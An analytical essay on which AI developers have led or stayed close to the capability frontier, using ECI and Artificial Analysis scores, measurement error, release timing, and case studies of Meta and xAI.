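Because the ECI keeps only one number per model, some readers think that it underrates Claude by giving too little credit for this kind of work. There is another reason to suspect the same thing. Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use chess-style ratings, because its method needs scores between 0 and 1. Claude models have done well on several of those, including AA-Briefcase, GDPval-AA and the Arena's web design board. In June 2026 Claude Fable 5 led other developers by nearly five points on the Artificial Analysis index, which includes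 such tests, and by less than one point on the ECI. (A point means something different on each index, so the gaps are not directly comparable.)

However, the "Claudiness" analysis dates from around the release of Gemini 3 in November 2025, and Claude's weakness in mathematics has since disappeared, as Fable 5's FrontierMath results show. The right weight for office work is also unclear, and an index that counts it heavily could overrate Claude instead.

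A correction to the scores would have to be large to change the history of the lead much. Adding one point to every Claude score in Epoch's September table would give Anthropic only one new lead, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet would hold for 29 days in early 2025. Adding two points would raise Anthropic's share of days in the lead from 16% to 24%, and OpenAI's share would still be 73%.

A more thorough answer would score each skill separately instead of using a single number. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the method to four skills. There may then be no overall leader, since one model can be best at some skills and worse at others.

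### Margins smaller than the error

Epoch AI estimates the error in its scores by recalculating the index 500 times on random resamples of the data. The spread of the results gives most models a 90% range, which is several points wide, while the median margin at a change of leader was about two points. Of the nine changes, only o1-mini's in September 2024 had a margin large enough that the new and old leaders' ranges did not overlap.

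Two ranges can overlap even when one model is very probably better, so it is more useful to estimate the chance that the new leader really was ahead. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% range is about 3.29 standard deviations wide. Claude 3 Opus has a range of 6.73 points, which gives a standard deviation of 2.0, and GPT-4 has a range of 9.28, which gives 2.8. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of the gap between the models is:

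√(2.0² + 2.8²) ≈ 3.5 points

The actual gap was 0.32 points, or about a tenth of one standard deviation. That makes the chance that Claude 3 Opus was the better model about 54%, which is hardly more than a coin flip. The same calculation for all nine changes gives:

| New leader | Previous best | Margin | Rough chance that the new leader was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | 0.32 | 54% |
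| GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | 1.10 | 66% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 1.20 | 73% |
| o1-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.64 | over 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | o1 | 1.96 | 88% |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.43 | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Pro | 2.77 | 96% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.01 | 88% |
| Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.77 | 61% |

The chances add up to about 7.2, so we should expect roughly seven of the nine new leaders to have been better than the model they replaced. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because many models were scored on the same tests and some of the errors in their scores will cancel out in a comparison.

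Measurement error can also hide changes of leader. Grok 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each scored less than a point below the record, and either may have been the best public model at the time.

Refits add to the uncertainty because Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so new results for one model can change another's score. If several strong new models do badly on a benchmark, its estimated difficulty will rise, and an older model that did well on it will gain points without anyone retesting it.

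GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 have swapped places because of this. Epoch AI first scored GPT-5.5 Pro at 159 in April 2026, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI Confirms GPT-5.5 Pro at ECI 159*. Fable 5 was ahead when it came out in June, behind in the data Epoch used to study how long leads last, and ahead again by September 1. Between the last two versions of the data, the 90% range for GPT-5.5 Pro narrowed from about 12 points to 6.

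Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have also changed order, by a larger amount. On April 24, 2026, the ECI scores were 158 for GPT-5.4 Pro, 157 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 156 for Claude Opus 4.7, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. In the September table, Claude Opus 4.7 is 1.3 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is now almost four points below GPT-5.4 Pro. At 14 points a year, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro has grown from less than one month to more than three, entirely because of changes in measurement.

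METR's estimates are even less certain. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to Zero Shot Press' *The Autonomous Frontier*. That range includes GPT-5's estimated horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that when METR re-estimated its figures in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%. This reduced Opus 4.5's horizon from 2.1 times GPT-5's to 1.5 times. METR also cut its estimate of the doubling time for horizons from 109 days to 89. Together, the two revisions cut the apparent gap between the models from almost four months to less than two.

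METR also skips some models. In May 2026 it had no estimate for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. It asks readers not to treat its results as a full record of the most capable models.

On the Arena, the November errors for the top ten models ranged from 3 to 10 rating points, depending mainly on the number of votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Fable 5.2 by 24 points. That lead is larger than the errors, but it means visitors would prefer Gemini only slightly more than half the time. Fable 5.2 had the same rating as Claude Opus 4.6, a February model that scored far lower on the ECI. Evidently, a model can improve greatly on difficult tests without its answers becoming more popular with visitors.

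### Staggered releases

Even with perfect measurements, a company could take the lead in public scores without ever being ahead in ability, because those scores only change when someone releases a model. A leader that released its last model five months ago may have improved a lot since then, but its public score still reflects that model.

Suppose that two developers both improve by r points a month, and that the follower is permanently d points behind. The leader releases a model, and t months later the follower releases its own. By then the follower has gained r × t points, but it started d points behind, so its margin over the leader's public model is:

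r × t − d

The follower therefore takes the lead if r × t > d, or equivalently if t > d ÷ r. Here d ÷ r is the number of months by which the follower trails, so a follower that is two months behind takes the lead whenever the leader's last model is more than two months old.

At 14 points a year, r is 1.17 points a month, and a two-month deficit is 2.33 points. If both companies release every six months and the follower releases halfway between the leader's models, then t is 3 and the follower's margin is:

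1.17 × 3 − 2.33 = 1.17 points

Suppose a company overtakes the leader every six months and stays ahead for three months, until the leader's next release. It then leads half of the time, and someone who counted only lead changes and days in the lead would wrongly conclude that the two companies were equally able.

Now suppose both release every two months. If the follower releases halfway between two of the leader's releases, t is 1 and its new model is 1.17 points short of the leader's. Even if it waits until just before the leader's next release, it can only draw level, so it never leads, although it is exactly as far behind as before.

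The halfway point is a convenient assumption. If the follower's releases instead fall at a random point in the leader's cycle, the follower leads on average for (T − L)² ÷ 2T² of the time, where T is the number of months between releases and L is the follower's lag in months, as long as T is at least L. With a two-month lag, the follower leads 22% of the time if releases come every six months, 13% if every four, 6% if every three and never if every two.

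The margins give information that the number of lead changes leaves out. In the six-month example, the follower takes the lead by 1.17 points, and the leader takes it back three months later by 5.83. If the companies were equal, both margins would be 3.5. In the record up to September 2026, Anthropic and Google overtook OpenAI by an average of 1.4 points, and OpenAI took the lead back by an average of 3.0. We would expect this if OpenAI was usually a little ahead, though o1-mini's large jump accounts for much of the difference.

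The table below applies the rule separately to each of the five times OpenAI lost the lead. It compares the new leader's margin with the points OpenAI would have gained since its last record if it had improved at the trend rate (6 points a year before September 2024 and 14 since).

| Model that overtook OpenAI | Days since OpenAI's last record | OpenAI's expected gain | Margin | Deficit that would fit |
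|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 352 | 5.8 | 0.3 | 5.5 points (11 months) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38 | 0.6 | 1.2 | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 points (1.5 months) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42 | 1.6 | 2.8 | none |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 point (1 month) |

Timing alone could explain three of the five. The most extreme case is Claude 3 Opus, which could have taken the lead even if Anthropic had been almost a year behind. Anthropic was probably closer than that, since the GPT-4 Turbo that OpenAI released 40 days later was only slightly better than Opus. The estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is more believable, because OpenAI had already shown results from o3 when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out, and released o3 three weeks later.

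The evidence suggests that OpenAI was not a month ahead of Claude Fable 5. If it had been, its next model should have beaten Fable 5 easily, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell short in July. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro won by more than OpenAI's expected gain, so their developers may really have been ahead, at least briefly.

The same test gives a clearer result for the four times OpenAI regained the lead. All four margins were larger than its rival's expected gain since the last record, so timing can't explain any of them.

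Developers now release models much faster than the six-month schedule in the example. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after that. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Google had released Gemini 4 Argon by October 27, Carbon by November 8 and Neon by November 18.

With about two and a half months between major models, a follower that releases halfway through the leader's cycle has to be less than five or six weeks behind to take the lead. A change of leader in late 2026 is therefore better evidence that the companies are close than one in early 2024, when GPT-4 was almost a year old. Shorter gaps between releases could also reduce the number of changes without any company pulling away. If everyone released monthly, a rival six weeks behind would never lead, and people could easily mistake that for decline.

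Releases that come within days of each other avoid most of this problem because neither company has had time to improve. There have been several since late 2025:

- In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.5, released six days later, by 3.1 points, or about 2.6 months of progress.
- On February 5, 2026, GPT-5.3 Codex beat Claude Opus 4.6 by 1.2 points, or about one month.
- In early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by two points, or about 1.7 months.
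- In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about level.

These gaps also have errors, and they leave out anything the companies had not released. But they measure relative ability more directly than the number of lead changes does, and they suggest that the top developers' best public models were zero to three months apart.

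## Who counts as a near-peer, and how many there have been

So far, the gaps have mostly been between companies that had just traded the lead or nearly had. The number of other developers close behind depends on how many months count as close. On Epoch AI's scores, about two American developers are usually within three months, and three or four are usually within six.

### Four dates and two limits

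The table below converts each developer's gap from points to months by dividing it by the rate at which the frontier was rising. At 14 points a year, three months equal 3.5 points and six months equal 7. In July 2024 the frontier was rising by only 6 points a year, so the three-month and six-month limits for that date are 1.5 and 3 points. The counts include the leader.

| | July 31, 2024 | August 15, 2025 | February 28, 2026 | August 15, 2026 |
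|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 130.00 | GPT-5, 150.00 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 156.22 | Claude Fable 5, 162.48 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 1.20 points, 2.4 months | leader | leader | GPT-5.5 Pro: 0.77 points, 0.7 months |
| Anthropic | leader | Claude Opus 4.1: 5.56 points, 4.8 months | Claude Opus 4.6: 1.24 points, 1.1 months | leader |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 2.83 points, 5.7 months | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 4.16 points, 3.6 months | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1.61 points, 1.4 months | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 5.36 points, 4.6 months |
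| xAI | no scored model | Grok 4: 3.09 points, 2.6 months | Grok 4.20: 4.13 points, 3.5 months | Grok 4.6: 6.33 points, 5.4 months |
| Meta | Llama 3.1-405B: 1.03 points, 2.1 months | Llama 4 Maverick: 16.97 points, 14.5 months | Llama 4 Maverick: 23.19 points, 19.9 months | Muse Spark 1.2: 7.32 points, 6.3 months |
| **Within three months** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Within six months** | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

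Four developers were within the six-month limit on each date, but the group changed. Meta was included in July 2024, and xAI had replaced it by August 2025. Only OpenAI was within three months on all four dates.

The other way to measure a lag is to look up when the frontier first passed a developer's score. This method gives the same counts for July 2024 and February 2026. For August 2025, it puts only OpenAI within three months, because o3 had passed Grok 4's score four months earlier. For August 2026, it puts xAI 6.3 months behind, leaving three developers within six months.

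The July 2024 count also depends on the assumed pace of progress. If progress had already sped up that April, as Epoch once estimated, Google was about 2.4 months behind in July instead of 5.7, and all four developers were within three months of the lead.

Some developers are so close to a limit that measurement error decides whether they count. In August 2026 Meta missed the six-month limit by 0.32 points, and xAI was inside it by 0.67 points. The rough calculation used to estimate whether each new leader was really better also gives the chance that each developer was really within six months: about 99% for OpenAI, 75% for Google, 62% for xAI and 45% for Meta. Adding these chances and counting Anthropic as one gives an expected total of 3.8 developers. Four is therefore a reasonable estimate, but it is much less clear which four developers qualify.

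### A count for every day

A single release can push several rivals past a limit at once. On August 6, 2025, four developers were within three months of the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-5 the next day, and the number fell to two. The release of GPT-5.4 Pro on March 5, 2026, reduced the number from three to one, although Anthropic missed the limit by just 0.07 points.

The number of developers within six months of the frontier fell most sharply on April 23, 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro reduced it from five to two, OpenAI and Anthropic. All five had been within that limit for the previous two weeks, the only time this has happened.

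They were still the only two on August 11. xAI released Grok 4.6 on August 12 and Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, so a count made a week before August 15 would have been two instead of four.

Counting near-peers every day is better. The table below covers the 719 days from September 12, 2024, when the faster pace began with the first reasoning models, to September 1, 2026.

| Developer | Share of days within three months | Share of days within six months |
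|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 41% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 34% | 78% |
| xAI | 18% | 37% |
| Meta | 0% | 2% |
| **Average number of developers** | 1.9 | 3.1 |

The second step of the argument from the record is that several developers stay within months of the frontier. If that means no more than six months behind, it is roughly true of three companies. OpenAI was never more than 2.4 months behind. Anthropic was more than six months behind for 69 days, after OpenAI released the full o1 in December 2024. Google was more than six months behind for 159 days, 112 of them between April and August 2026.

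With a three-month limit, the claim is false. OpenAI was alone on 28% of days and had one rival on another 51%. Three developers were within that limit on 21% of days, and four were on only two days, just before GPT-5's release.

Staggered releases make these swings look larger than they were. Google, for example, was absent for a long stretch of 2026 partly because it released only its smaller Flash models for most of that year.

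### Chinese developers

Four Chinese companies have been close enough to compare with the Americans. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud company, while DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) are specialized AI developers. The table shows how far each company's best model lags behind the American frontier, calculated in the same way.

| Developer | July 31, 2024 | August 15, 2025 | February 28, 2026 | August 15, 2026 |
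|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | no scored model | 8.1 months | 6.9 months | 4.4 months |
| Alibaba | 9.3 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months | 5.2 months |
| DeepSeek | 10.8 months | 6.9 months | 8.4 months | 6.3 months |
| Z.ai | no recent score | no recent score | 8.6 months | 9.0 months |

In August 2026 the scores of Chinese and American developers overlapped. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.33, just above Google's 157.12. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.42, just above xAI's 156.15, and DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.02 points above Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. These differences are far smaller than the errors in the scores, so each pair was effectively tied.

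If Chinese developers count, six companies were within six months of the frontier that August. Extending the limit by ten days would have added DeepSeek and Meta, for a total of eight. With a three-month limit, there were still only two, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A Chinese developer has been even closer. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model released on January 20, 2025, scored 139.72, about 2.5 months behind OpenAI's o1. Google was then 6.4 months behind and Anthropic 7.2. DeepSeek remained OpenAI's closest rival for five weeks, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

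No Chinese model has led the ECI, however. Using data through December 2025, Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The four-month minimum is longer than R1's 2.5 months, probably because Epoch measured how long China took to match an American score. R1 came 130 days, just over four months, after o1-mini, which it beat by three points.

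The Chinese models' scores may be too high, which would make the true gap larger than the measured one. Most of these models have open weights, and Epoch AI notes some evidence that developers tune open-weight models more aggressively to benchmarks.

Kimi K3's results on a private test are evidence against this, at least for that model. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranks it second on AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, behind Claude Fable 5 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot could not have trained on the questions, because Artificial Analysis keeps them private. But this is only one test, and Kimi K3's successor did much worse on a wider set of private tests that autumn.

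### Other counts

Stanford HAI concluded that the best models were converging, because the top four companies on the Arena were within 25 points of each other in March 2026, compared with about 97 in the previous year's report.

The number of companies again depends on the limit. Alibaba was 54 points behind Anthropic, DeepSeek 79, and the French company Mistral 87, so a limit of 100 points gives seven companies instead of four. Meta was 168 points behind.

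An Arena gap is also hard to compare with a lag in months. On the standard chess scale, a 79-point gap means visitors would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time, yet at the end of February DeepSeek was more than eight months behind the frontier on the ECI. Many visitors ask for things both models do well, then choose on style or almost at random. The Arena can therefore make developers look closer together than tests of difficult work do.

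In July 2026, Artificial Analysis used a fixed threshold instead, counting the developers that had scored above 50 on its index at the time. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had done so before June. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in mid-June. Then xAI, Meta and Moonshot passed the threshold within eight days in July, with scores of 54, 51 and 57. Artificial Analysis described this as the frontier opening up, from two developers to six in six weeks.

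A fixed mark is a weak test of who is close to the leader, because the number of developers above it can only rise. Every serious developer will eventually pass it, even if the leader is far ahead by then. The July count is therefore better evidence that several companies had matched the spring's best models than that they had caught up with the summer's.

The same scores give fewer near-peers when measured by distance from the leader. Claude Fable 5 led with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 59. Three developers were within three points of the leader, four were within six, and it takes a limit of nine points to include all six. The ECI results for that day, July 17, were similar. Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot were within six months of the frontier, while Meta and xAI were about seven months behind and Z.ai nine.

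Google was missing from the list of six, although it was ahead of xAI, Meta and Z.ai on the ECI. It returned to the list on September 30, when its Gemini 4 Argon scored 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's last model above the Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Google as back in the top three. Google was then offering the model only to selected users, so a strict definition that counted only public models would have excluded Google for longer.

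### Why the same field can look crowded or sparse

Less than four weeks later, Google seemed to have fallen behind again. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Gemini 4 Argon was sixth with a score of 50. Neither Astra nor Argon was new, but the gap between them had grown from zero to seven points.

Most of the explanation is in the difficulty of the tests. The S-shaped curve behind the ECI makes this easy to see. Suppose three models have capabilities of 4, 3 and 2, and α is 1. They would get the following scores on an easy, a medium and a very hard benchmark:

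| Benchmark difficulty | Model at 4 | Model at 3 | Model at 2 | Gap between best and worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (easy) | 98% | 95% | 88% | 10 points |
| 3 (medium) | 73% | 50% | 27% | 46 points |
| 8 (very hard) | 2% | 1% | 0% | 2 points |

The models are equally far apart in every row, but they look nearly equal on the easy test and the very hard one. As models improve, a test moves from the bottom row to the top. An index made of aging tests will therefore show the gaps between models shrinking even if nobody is catching up, and replacing those tests will widen the measured gaps again.

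Version 5 includes a real example, CritPt v2, a set of 70 research-level physics questions. Artificial Analysis left out the 30 questions that seven frontier models had solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72% and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 45%, a gap of 27 points. If both models had also solved the 30 easier questions, they would have scored 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points.

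The two halves of HLE-Diamond, a test of expert questions, are another example. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 78% on its reasoning questions. On its knowledge questions, where the leading models scored lower, Claude led 58% to 50%.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that every benchmark belongs to the period when it was designed, so measuring all past models with a single set of benchmarks is a mistake.

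Scores depend on how private the test material is as well as how difficult it is. Version 5 relies more on private material than the September versions did, so a model tuned to public tests would lose ground. The open-weight models did lose ground. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released, scored 46. The best models with available weights, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, scored 32, below even Claude Haiku 5.5, from Anthropic's cheapest tier. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test in which models carry out scientific research on a computer, most open-weight models scored under 10%, while Astra scored 63%.

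Artificial Analysis changed the tuning and the difficulty at once, so it isn't possible to say how much of this comes from each. The mix of skills changed too. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest on AutomationBench-AA, the test of business software, but that test counts for only 5% of the index.

The "top five places" also make the field look smaller than it was, because Anthropic and OpenAI each sell several strong models and can fill all five even when a third company is just behind. With one model counted per company, the order was Anthropic at 58, OpenAI at 57, Google at 50 and Moonshot at 46. This leaves out Meta and xAI, whose overall scores Artificial Analysis did not highlight.

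The ECI had shown more developers near the lead that same week. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart reported that Gemini 4 Argon had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 at 166 and that Google was the closest it had been to the frontier since February. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. If Astra was still about two points above Fable 5.1, as it had been in September, Google was less than two months behind.

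The new tests had revealed Google's October deficit, but Google then closed the gap on the harder index too, when Gemini 4 Carbon scored ten points more than Argon had 12 days earlier. Anthropic soon retook first place with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 65 according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, but all three companies were still within about five points of each other.

### Two, three or many

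People who follow the industry closely disagree about the number of contenders, and much of the disagreement is about what they are counting.

Those who count many near-peers usually look at scores that several companies have reached. Artificial Analysis did this in July, and Stanford HAI placed Alibaba and DeepSeek in the top tier of the Arena along with the four American companies. Cloutier and colleagues look at paid work instead. They argue that competition for customers now extends beyond what they call the OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly, because Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. By contrast, they say nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, despite its high scores.

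Those who count two give more weight to the very top of the rankings or to the hardest work. Parekh, for example, described a two-horse race at the top of the ECI. Kan and colleagues considered Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, an impressive improvement but still overrated.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, counted three near-peers and later two. In an October 2025 guide quoted by Tanglao (2025), he told readers who wanted to pay for AI to choose among Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. In February 2026, One Useful Thing called their latest versions "the big three frontier models." By July 27, 2026, he had dropped Gemini from the list. Willison (2026) attributes this to Google's lack of an established product for handing an AI many hours of work at a time.

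Mollick would recommend products from only two companies, but he still counted Google's models among those at the frontier. In One Useful Thing's *The Twilight of the Chatbots*, written that summer, he says that three American companies make the frontier models, though Google had not released a new one for a while. He puts the Chinese open-weight models six to 12 months behind and warns that they do not always do as well in practice as on benchmarks.

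His lists only partly follow the ECI scores. In October 2025, xAI was slightly ahead of Google on the ECI, but he recommended Google. His choices in February and July 2026 matched the ECI better. At the end of February, only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were within three months of the frontier, and in late July only Anthropic and OpenAI were.

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, also puts the number low. In the interview *Sundar Pichai's Warning* (2026), he said that "a few labs are really at the frontier and then there's a big gap." In another, *Sundar Pichai on A.I. Backlash, the Future of Work* (2026), he called Google the only large company at the frontier and mentioned "a couple of startups" that had made extraordinary progress. He didn't name the startups, but he presumably meant OpenAI and Anthropic, which would make three frontier labs including Google.

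He conceded that Google was a bit behind in long-running coding work. He said that public opinion about who is ahead can swing within four to six weeks because the leading developers train their large models on different schedules, so their releases are staggered and their peaks do not coincide. He is well placed to know this, but he also has an obvious interest in claiming that Google's weak periods are temporary.

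The scores from the time of the interviews, around May 20, 2026, do not support his claim of a big gap. OpenAI scored 161.71, Anthropic 155.93, Google 154.61, Alibaba 153.55, Meta 152.56 and xAI 152.09. The only big gap was between OpenAI and everyone else. Google was much closer to Alibaba, and even to xAI, than to OpenAI.

His description fits the autumn better. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 60 and 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the best score from a Chinese company in late October was 46. On the ECI, though, Google was in the top group only because of a model it released that autumn. Before that release, it had been more than six months behind for almost four months.

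## Meta and xAI as tests of who can stay near the front

Meta and xAI account for much of the change in these counts. Each has come within about a point of the frontier on the ECI, fallen at least nine points behind and then partly recovered. Both had more chips than almost any other developer while they fell behind, so their records are a good test of what staying close requires.

The table compares each company's best model with the frontier just before and after the company's main releases, using Epoch AI's September data. Since September 2024, one point has equaled a little less than a month.

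| Release | Date | ECI | Points behind just before | Points behind just after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Meta** | | | | |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Jul 2024 | 128.97 | 7.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 133.03 | 15.7 | 11.6 |
| Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | 152.56 | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Jul 2026 | 154.33 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Aug 2026 | 155.16 | 8.2 | 7.3 |
| **xAI** | | | | |
| Grok-2 | Dec 2024 | 130.76 | no earlier score | 5.9 |
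| Grok 3 | Apr 2025 | 139.07 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 146.91 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | Feb 2026 | 152.09 | 9.3 | 4.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | Jul 2026 | 153.90 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | Aug 2026 | 156.15 | 8.6 | 6.3 |

Epoch dates Grok 3 from April 2025, when xAI opened it to developers, although the public could use it from February.

### What went wrong with Llama 4

Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on about 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In October 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company was training Llama 4 on more than 100,000 of them, a larger cluster than any he had seen reported elsewhere. But Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored only 4.06 points more than Llama 3.1-405B. The frontier rose by 14.63 points in the eight and a half months between the two releases.

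Part of the gap arose because the best models of the day were reasoning models and the Llama 4 models were not. Maverick was also weak compared with other models without reasoning. The best of those, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 4.60 points higher than Maverick, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, scored 7.00 points higher than GPT-4.5. On that rough split, the lack of reasoning explains about 60% of Meta's deficit and a weaker underlying model explains the rest.

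Meta could have learned from published work on both problems. In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model without reasoning that matched the score Maverick later got. A month later, DeepSeek released R1 and described how it had trained the model to reason. R1 came out 76 days before Maverick and scored 6.69 points higher.

Meta also lost trust over its test results. It advertised an Arena rating that belonged to an experimental chat version of Maverick, not the model people could download. *Life After Llama* reports that critics alleged Meta had trained Llama 4 on data containing the answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied this. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the team had used different versions of the model on different benchmarks to get better results. If the critics were right, Maverick's scores were too high and Meta was even further behind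 than the ECI suggests.

### The new laboratory

Zuckerberg replaced most of the people in charge of Meta's AI work. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer. Wang's new organization, Meta Superintelligence Labs, offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to BusinessGhana's *Meta debuts the Muse Spark model in a ground up overhaul*.

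The new lab released no competitive model during the rest of 2025. In early April 2026, Meta's best scored model was still Maverick, which was 25.5 points and almost 22 months behind the frontier. Muse Spark, released a year after Llama 4 and ten months after the Scale AI deal, then closed more than three quarters of that gap.

The cost of Meta's recovery is hard to estimate because the Scale AI stake is the only large item with a clear price. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to $72 billion in 2025, but the company also uses its data centers to rank posts and choose advertisements. Muse Spark may have been fairly cheap to train. According to Particle News' *Meta Launches Muse Spark, a Proprietary Model From Superintelligence Labs*, Meta says the model can match Maverick's main abilities with less than a tenth of the computing.

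The claimed tenfold saving may help explain why Llama 4 failed. Any competent lab would have made some of that saving, because methods improve every year across the industry. But a saving that large suggests that Meta used its chips badly in 2025, and that buying more of them would not have solved the problem.

Meta also stopped releasing its best model's weights. At first, Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products and in a private preview for selected partners. Axios' *Meta's AI catch-up effort gets a new look* (2026) pointed out that outside developers still had no general access in early July, and that Meta had not released an open model it had promised. General access came that week, with Muse Spark 1.1. LLM Reference's *Muse Models by AI at Meta* dates a model called Muse Spark Open to October, so Meta seems to have kept its promise about six months late.

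### How far Meta has come back

Muse Spark was strongest in areas that suit a consumer assistant. In Meta's own tests, it scored 42.8% on the hard part of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, compared with 40.1% for GPT-5.4. It also narrowly led in Meta's test of web research. On the ECI, it was 6.0 points behind the frontier, or about five months. Meta stayed within six months of the frontier for only 15 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro.

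The next two versions didn't make up the lost ground. Between April and early August, Meta's best score rose by 2.6 points, while the frontier rose by 3.9. Weiss (2026), in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*, reported Meta's claim that version 1.1 beat Google's latest Gemini at coding and reasoning. The claim is plausible, since the two companies were effectively tied on the ECI at the time, but Google was then in its weakest stretch of the year. Osmani, in *Notes on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1*, called the release a real turnaround and thought skeptics were underselling it, which is a reasonable view when the release is compared with Meta's position in March.

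Muse Wonder, which followed in October, did better with the public. It ranked third on the Arena in mid-November and slipped to fourth in the week of November 16 to 22, when Google's Gemini 4 Neon entered above it, IT Home reported. Google held all three places above it, so Meta ranked second among companies. Muse Wonder was 16 rating points behind the leader, which means visitors would have preferred Google's best model to it about 52% of the time. Meta charged the same for Muse Wonder as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5, and twice what Google charged for Gemini 4 Carbon.

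The Arena is the measure most favorable to Meta. Artificial Analysis found a larger gap in difficult work. On its coding agent index in July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 69 and the best model scored 80.

### How xAI caught up

xAI released its first model in November 2023, four months after it announced itself to the public. After OpenAI's full o1 came out in December 2024, xAI was almost 12 points behind the frontier. Seven months later, Grok 4 was 0.6 points behind. xAI's best score had risen at a rate of about 28 points a year, twice the pace of the frontier.

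Fast construction helped xAI. The company brought the first part of Colossus, its data center in Memphis, online in 122 days, and the first part of Colossus II in 91 days, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for its sale of shares. SpaceX compares this with an industry norm of about two years for a new 100-megawatt site. The comparison somewhat favors xAI because the company put Colossus in an existing factory building, but few rivals have built anything so large so quickly.

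xAI also had a proven way to use the chips. For Grok 4 it applied reinforcement learning, the method behind o1 and R1, with more than ten times the computing it had used before. Meta had plenty of chips in the same months, but released no reasoning model.

### Why more chips did not keep xAI close

Grok 4 stayed within three months of the frontier until November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro came out. By February 2026, xAI was 9.3 points behind. Grok 4.20 cut the gap to 4.1 points, but it was back above nine in late April. Grok 4.3 Beta, released that month, scored about three points less than Grok 4.20. Over the 13 months from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6, xAI's best score rose by about 8.5 points a year, while the frontier rose by nearly 14.

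xAI was adding chips faster than ever during this period. Its computing capacity grew from 0.4 to 1.4 gigawatts in the year to mid-2026. The prospectus predicts that the leaders in AI will be the companies that can expand their computing fastest. xAI had a strong claim to that title, and it lost ground anyway.

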